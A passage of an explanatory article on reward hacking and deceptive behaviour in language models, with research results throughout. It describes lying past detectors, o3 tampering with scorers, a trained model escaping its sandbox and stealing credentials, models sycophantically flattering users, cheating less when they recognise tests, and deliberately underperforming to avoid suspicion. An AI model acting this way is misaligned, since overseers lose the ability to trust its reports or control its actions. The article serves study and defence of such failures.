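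Cundy and Gleave simulated the preference labels instead of collecting them from people. They gave a truthful answer a score of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to choose between answers. An undetected lie is therefore preferred to a truthful answer about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. SOLiD is still closer to RLHF than most experiments with alternative rewards, because its policy trains against a learned reward model.

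An undetected lie still scores highest. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie picked at random scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. At t = 0.7 this is −0.1, far below the 1 for a truthful answer. A policy that can't predict which lies the detector will miss should therefore become honest, and the experiments tested whether a policy could learn to predict this.

### How accurate the lie detector has to be

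With GRPO, the policies did learn to tell when the detector was too weak. Once it caught fewer than about 75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained policy's answers were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They describe three of the trained policies in detail:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used for labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
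|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. It trains on prepared pairs of answers, so the policy can't learn by trial and error which of its own lies earn a high reward. However, DPO usually produces somewhat weaker models than training on a policy's own answers.

The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers both deceptive and undetected. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength made much less difference. The starting model was already fairly honest, so the penalty may not work as well with a dishonest one.

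A more accurate reward model generally made deception worse at the same detector accuracy. The usual advice for RLHF is to improve the reward model, which delays over-optimisation. Here, though, the labels favour undetected lies, and a better reward model reproduces that preference more faithfully. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data.

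### Lie detectors for larger models

Larger models could make SOLiD safer, because their internal activity separates truth from lies more clearly, or riskier, because their reward models can learn the cheap labellers' mistakes from fewer examples. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested the effect of size in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), using five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its starting point.

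With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The decline was statistically robust for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. To compare runs, the team counted a lie as undetected if it got past the detector at one fixed, fairly strict threshold, which differed from the thresholds used in labelling.

Better detection explains only part of the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, each model learned to imitate the preferred answers, and the larger models were more honest after this stage. In the statistical analysis, a policy's honesty then had about as much weight as the reward model's preference for undetected lies. A 14% rate is also high for a task where every lie contradicts information in the conversation.

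The team also tested SOLiD-Defer, a version that gives every flagged answer a score of −1 without asking an expensive labeller. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, the rate of undetected deception was about 10% to 20%, similar to the full method's. The two versions differ only in how they treat honest answers that the detector wrongly flags, which were rare in the main experiments.

False alarms were much more common when the detector was trained on a different dataset. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same dataset wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report rates of 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen with detectors trained on other data. For every 10,000 honest Qwen answers, expensive labellers would review at least 4,300 instead of 190, so the method would save little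 money. The same problem arose when a detector trained on other models' text was applied to the policy's own answers.

In one test, false alarms did not make the policy trained with SOLiD-Defer more deceptive, even when the detector flagged up to about half of the honest answers. When the detector flags both answers in a pair, they get equal scores and the choice between them is random, which adds noise but no consistent preference for lying.

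Using the detector only for labelling, as SOLiD does, also seems to matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2026 work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who put similar classifiers directly into the reward. Doing so could lead to obfuscation, although a strong enough KL penalty or a suitable weight on the detector's penalty prevented it. SOLiD still needs to be tested with human labellers, with models that reason at length, and with ordinary preference data, which seldom pairs a truthful answer with a lie.

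### Confining what detected cheating teaches

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning) leaves the reward and the labels alone. Like the audit-based correction that Moya and colleagues proposed, it changes how the policy learns from an answer. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Developers keep the "retain" adapter after training and remove the "forget" adapter. Training works as follows:

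1. The policy answers with both adapters switched on, and the main reward scores every answer as usual.
2. The monitor flags the answers in which it detects cheating.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with twice the normal strength.
4. In a separate set of tasks where cheating is impossible, the policy practises with only the retain adapter, so that it learns to work without the other one.
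5. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

Detected and undetected cheating earn the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding detection. Without the double-strength update, detected cheating would change the policy less than undetected cheating, and the monitor would again act as a penalty.

GRAFT also has to change how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose two flagged cheats and one correct honest answer each earn a reward of 1, and a wrong honest answer earns 0. The usual group mean is 0.75, so before scaling, the correct honest answer would get an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. The retain adapter would then learn mostly what to avoid. GRAFT calculates the mean from only the unflagged answers, which gives 0.5, so the two honest answers get +0.5 and −0.5.

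### GRAFT against a penalty

In their main experiment, Ward and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic game in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. The model submits both a solution and the test that checks it, and the reward depends only on whether the solution passes that test. This allows three main kinds of cheating. The monitor detects every case of one kind and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples that made it cheat in 4.7% of its answers.

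With a penalty for detected cheating, the policy stopped cheating in the way the monitor could detect but cheated in another way on about 26% of problems. Changing the size of the penalty gave similar results. The monitor would no longer flag anything, so a developer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the policy was honest.

With GRAFT, the policy cheated on up to 38% of problems while both adapters were on. When the researchers removed the forget adapter, the rate fell to 1.6%, averaged over eight runs. On a version of the game that made cheating impossible, the policy's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. In a comparison without routing, where every answer updated both adapters, deleting one adapter still left the cheating rate at about 22%. Most of the benefit therefore came from controlling which adapters each answer updated,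 rather than from deletion alone.

Inoculation prompting is a simpler method in which researchers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable or even required, and drop the instruction afterwards. It was less effective than GRAFT in the main experiment but matched it when only half of the problems allowed cheating.

### Why undetected cheating may disappear too

Undetected cheats still update the retain adapter, so GRAFT could fail in the same way as a penalty. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it often doesn't. If the policy already earns full reward through detected cheating, it gains little by discovering another kind. The forget adapter may also make cheating in general more likely, so that an undetected cheat is already probable and therefore changes the policy less. Or an undetected cheat may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter has already learned.

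The arithmetic game supports the first explanation, because undetected kinds of cheating never became common there. But that explanation can't account for all the results from six simpler tasks, in which the researchers trained a model with 135 million parameters. In some of these tasks, the policy used undetected cheats throughout training, yet removing the forget adapter still suppressed them. The evidence for the other two explanations is weak.

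GRAFT depends on undetected cheating having enough in common with detected cheating. When Ward and colleagues swapped which forms of cheating the monitor could detect in one of the simple tasks, the final policy cheated about 60% of the time. GRAFT can also fail if the policy cheats on every problem, because then there is no honest work to reinforce. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Task performance was often lower than with a penalty, and it fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks without separate practice for the retain adapter.

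Random misses by the monitor were less harmful. When the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheats it could recognise, GRAFT often still reduced cheating considerably and always did better than a penalty that used the same monitor.

The largest test used Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, but no reinforcement learning. The model imitated recorded attempts at computer tasks. Half of the attempts contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When they told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest attempts each cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods left cheating below about 5%, so the experiment couldn't separate them clearly. The researchers ran each method only once, and a fixed set of recordings can't show whether a policy would adapt to the monitor.

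In all the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors were simple programs whose blind spots the researchers had chosen, and the model gave a single answer to each task. A language model used as a monitor makes less predictable errors, and an agent that works for hours has many more ways to cheat.

### Choosing how to use a detector

| Use of the detector | What a flag changes | What undetected cheating earns | Main condition for success |
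|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The reward | More than detected cheating | The detector catches nearly every form of cheating the policy can find |
| Closer review (SOLiD) | The preference labels | A high reward, if the reward model has learned the cheap labellers' errors | The detector is accurate on the data in use, and the policy stays near an honest starting model |
| Separate parameters (GRAFT) | Which parameters learn | The same as detected cheating | Undetected cheating resembles the detected kind |

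Nobody has compared all three on the same task. Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT directly with a penalty, but they deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which a penalty fails, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Their main reward came from programs. Only the SOLiD experiments used a reward model trained on preferences, and those preferences were simulated.

False alarms also have different effects under each method. A penalty discourages the honest work that the detector flags, whereas SOLiD spends expensive labour reviewing it. GRAFT stores what the policy learns from that work in parameters that developers later delete. If a detector raises many false alarms but misses little cheating, closer review may be the safest choice, provided the developer can afford it.

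A developer with several monitors could both penalise what the most reliable ones detect and use the others to route updates. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one other detector out of training, to check whether the policy has adapted to the detectors used to train it.

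## What is seen in frontier models

Companies train their most capable models on several rewards at once and seldom publish the mixture. Outsiders can test a finished model and show that reward exploitation persists at full scale. But they can seldom tell which reward caused it, because they can't remove one reward, repeat the training and compare the results.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

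The clearest public failure of a reward based on human approval is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which OpenAI soon withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

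The ratings were useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but adding them reduced the relative weight of the other rewards. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. If the primary reward's weight drops to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70, even though the individual scores are unchanged.

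OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A quick rating records whether an answer pleased the user at that moment. A user who is told that their bad business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up and discover the problem months later.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem and that its testers were told to look at tone and style, but not explicitly at sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because trials with a small number of users had gone well. Those trials measured thumbs-up ratings, usage and preferences between answers. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these measures for the same reason it did well in training.

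*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that after withdrawing the update, OpenAI planned to refine its training techniques, rewrite ChatGPT's system prompt and add safeguards for honesty. With so many changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much of any later improvement is due to the reward.

### Cheating on automatically scored tasks

A capable agent may be able to interfere with a program that scores its work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes many such cases. Most involved o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program searched the running software for the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned that answer and disabled the mechanism needed to time the work properly. In another, o3 redefined equality so that every comparison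 between its output and the right answer came out true.

An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's two collections of tasks. On the other, RE-Bench, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30%, and it cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the model worked through different software.

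These counts are probably too low. METR used two methods to find cheating in runs by an older Claude model. A search for implausibly high scores found three cases and an AI monitor found four, but only two cases were found by both. If the methods miss cases independently, this overlap suggests about six cases in total, including one that neither found. This estimate is very rough, but it is consistent with METR's warning that it may have missed a significant share of cases.

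o3 could often identify what its designers wanted, which the CoastRunners agent had no way to do. After o3 planned the trick with the graphics processor, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, it consistently judged its cheating acceptable. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect on the one task where METR tried this. Even when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with real research, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

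o3 earned no reward for its scores in these tests. METR therefore thinks it learned to cheat during training, on tasks that resembled the tests. METR could not inspect that training, but it expects similar behaviour wherever a model can earn reward by convincing a judge, including when no program does the scoring.

### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

If training rewards cheating often enough, a model may learn not just particular tricks but to work out what the grader rewards and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that does what the grader rewards and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever those are the same thing.

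The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made them disagree. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure of reward-seeking is

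P(breaks promise | grader rewards completion) − P(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty)

A model that ignored the grader would score zero or less. The team applied the test to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time with the first set of documents and 24% with the second, a difference of 16 percentage points. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, a difference of 78 points.

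Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding style preferences, such as whether to use double quotes. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents contained conflicting preferences from two other authorities, so it is unlikely that the model had simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

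The researchers also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The original model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

None of the o3 versions had received safety training, so the results don't show how reward-seeking the released model was. The method can also fail with newer models. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote code in the user's style because it recognised that the conflict between grader and user was a test.

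Højmark and colleagues connect their results with 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on open reward hacking made a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat, partly prevented this because cheating no longer went against the model's instructions. But later work found that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

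### A model trained on exploitable tasks

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how far such misbehaviour could go in a large model. They used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider this a plausible picture of what an ordinary training run might produce if Anthropic did not work hard to prevent and detect reward hacking.

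The model, named Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and then behaved worse in simulations, where it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked a third party's systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning during these actions showed a strong desire for a high score.

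The simulations imitated real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. In the simulated version, Hacker-Opus stole credentials for the computing cluster and tried to take over the grader.

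The starting model never carried out unauthorised attacks. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to the real incidents. But comparing one model before and after training can't by itself separate the effect of the cheating from the effect of so much additional reinforcement learning.

Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving could not increase its reward. Qi and colleagues found no signs of self-preservation, sabotage of research or planning for reward beyond the current task. They warn that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have revealed a problem. A low rate of misbehaviour on such tests is therefore weak evidence about a model that pursues reward.

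### Rates in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat rarely on at least one independent test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the results of 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal reports from the same benchmark:

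| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models means little, but their gap from the models at the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

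The benchmark's broad definition of cheating covers both tampering with a scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That agent may have been careless rather than seeking a high score, so the benchmark's cheating rates don't measure reward-seeking alone.

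### Why other tests give different rates

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found much more cheating with a different design. Twelve models, all older than the leaders in Gray Swan's table, played 21 text games with access to a simulated file system. The files contained planted temptations, such as a puzzle's solution or a game's buggy code. A program recorded every time a model used one, so nobody had to judge the model's intentions.

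On average, the models cheated in 17.2% of sessions, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each session had three games and counted as cheating if the model cheated in any of them. A model that cheated in 6% of games, independently each time, would therefore cheat in about 17% of sessions. Cheating also depended heavily on the kind of temptation, as GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions but exploited bugs in 28% of sessions.

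Harder puzzles generally led to more cheating. In longer sessions of the word game Wordle, models often played several games before they cheated, but after cheating once they almost always cheated again. Forbidding cheating reduced the rate for all five models in that part of the study but didn't bring it to zero.

The cheating rate researchers find also depends on how closely they look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, examined 1,518 attempts by 22 frontier models at hacking puzzles. Of the successful attempts, 37.1% involved cheating, mostly by finding the answer on the internet or in the test's own files. An earlier audit of a similar benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs. Excluding cheating lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Strict instructions that listed the forbidden methods and threatened failure cut the cheating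 rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more under some of the instructions.

On a third benchmark, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, reward hacking rates among 13 models ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them did not admit it when asked. A year earlier, o3 had been more willing to admit cheating to METR, though on different tasks.

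Not every kind of misbehaviour has declined. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports simulated cybersecurity tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, with OpenAI's filters for such activity switched off. The model attacked targets outside the permitted ones more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came from more ordinary tasks, but it means the improvement was either recent or limited to some kinds of task.

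### Breaking a rule or misreading it

GPT-6 Astra also appeared to cheat at chess. According to the prompt, the test measured the model's ability to play, and only a win would count. The model played 20 games against a strong program and used a chess engine in every one, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final report.

However, the prompt had not forbidden the engine. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, points out that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang's prompt defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model didn't use the engine in any of five games and lost them all. Just changing "your ability" to "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

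Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence of deliberate rule-breaking than it appeared. A reader of the forum post replied that this helps little in practice, because users need the model to do what they intend before anyone has found the wording that works. The experiment also shows that a model can give up a certain win once the rule is clear. A model that optimized only for the score would have kept using the engine, unless it predicted that the grader would check.

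### Better rewards or better guesses

There are two main explanations for the newest models' low rates of cheating. One is that developers have improved the rewards by fixing flawed test suites and removing exploitable tasks, so models are rewarded less for cheating in training and cheat less everywhere. The other is that models have become better at recognising when someone is checking for cheating, and behave well mainly then. METR anticipated this possibility in 2025, when it warned that the disappearance of obvious hacking would be a reason to look more carefully.

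The most direct evidence for the second explanation comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested models on a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

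Even without the sentence, then, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor. This may be real improvement, but it could also come from the model recognising the test unaided. Suppose Fable 5.2 cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 57% of the time otherwise, and let s be the share of runs in which it recognises one. Then

0.07s + 0.57(1 − s) = 0.34

which gives s = 0.46. If the model recognised the test in a little under half of the runs, its underlying tendency to cheat need not have changed at all.

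That share is plausible. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The tasks and model were different, so the similarity to 46% is only suggestive. As cheema objects, the figure also doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

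peralice found other reasons to doubt that Fable 5.2 had stopped cheating. On a larger set of tempting tasks, it cheated in about 10% of runs, far less than the 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's benchmark. In some of its apparently honest runs, it had misreported the numbers that its code used. It also exploited a weakness in an ordinary benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, but describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative.

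Anthropic's models also show direct signs of reasoning about graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, a Claude Mythos model once gained access to the right answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training problem whose published answer Fable 5.2 knew was wrong. The model weighed giving the true answer against giving the one it expected to be marked correct, and in such cases it sometimes gave the answer it expected to be marked correct.

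Still, guessing what the grader wants can't explain all the cheating, and imitation seems to play a part as well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied teams of agents that could see one another's work. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An agent interested only in approval should have avoided a method that had just been rejected.

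The evidence suggests that recognising tests accounts for a good part of Fable 5.2's low rates. There is much less evidence for the GPT-6.2 models, which have the lowest rates of all, because peralice's one-sentence comparison covers only Claude models and the chess games involved an earlier GPT-6 model. Even the one-sentence comparison has an innocent interpretation. Fable 5.2 may have taken the added sentence to mean that its conduct mattered more than its score, which would clarify the task just as Hoang's definition did.

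### Evidence that would separate them

A better version of that experiment would change whether the model thinks it is being tested without giving it new information about the task. Researchers could suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test, then measure whether the model cheats more. The cheating rate should stay low if the rewards have improved, but if it rises back toward the level of older models, the earlier drop depended on the model recognising tests.

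Auditors could also collect real tasks in which someone later discovered an unplanned loophole, and check whether new models exploit these loopholes as rarely as they exploit deliberate traps. Logs of ordinary use would be better still, since a model has less reason to suspect a test there. Better rewards should make models cheat less in all of these settings, whereas better guessing about when they are being tested should reduce cheating mostly in recognisable traps. Auditors would have to read the models' work closely, because a model can stop mentioning its hacking without giving it up. This happened both when OpenAI deliberately tested a penalty on written reasoning and when Google accidentally applied one during a training run.

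Researchers could also apply Højmark and colleagues' method to successive releases. A model can cheat rarely and still change its behaviour sharply when it learns that the grader rewards something else. A low cheating rate with a large shift would suggest that the model was guessing what the grader rewards, while a fall in both would suggest a real change in what training had taught. If a model recognises this test too, the researchers would first need to disguise it.

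The decisive experiment, which only developers can run, would train two copies of one model with the same data and compute, one on the original tasks and one on repaired versions. Qi and colleagues have shown what misbehaviour the exploitable tasks can produce at this scale. Training a matched model on repaired tasks, then testing it with and without signs of a grader, would show how much of that misbehaviour the repairs prevent.
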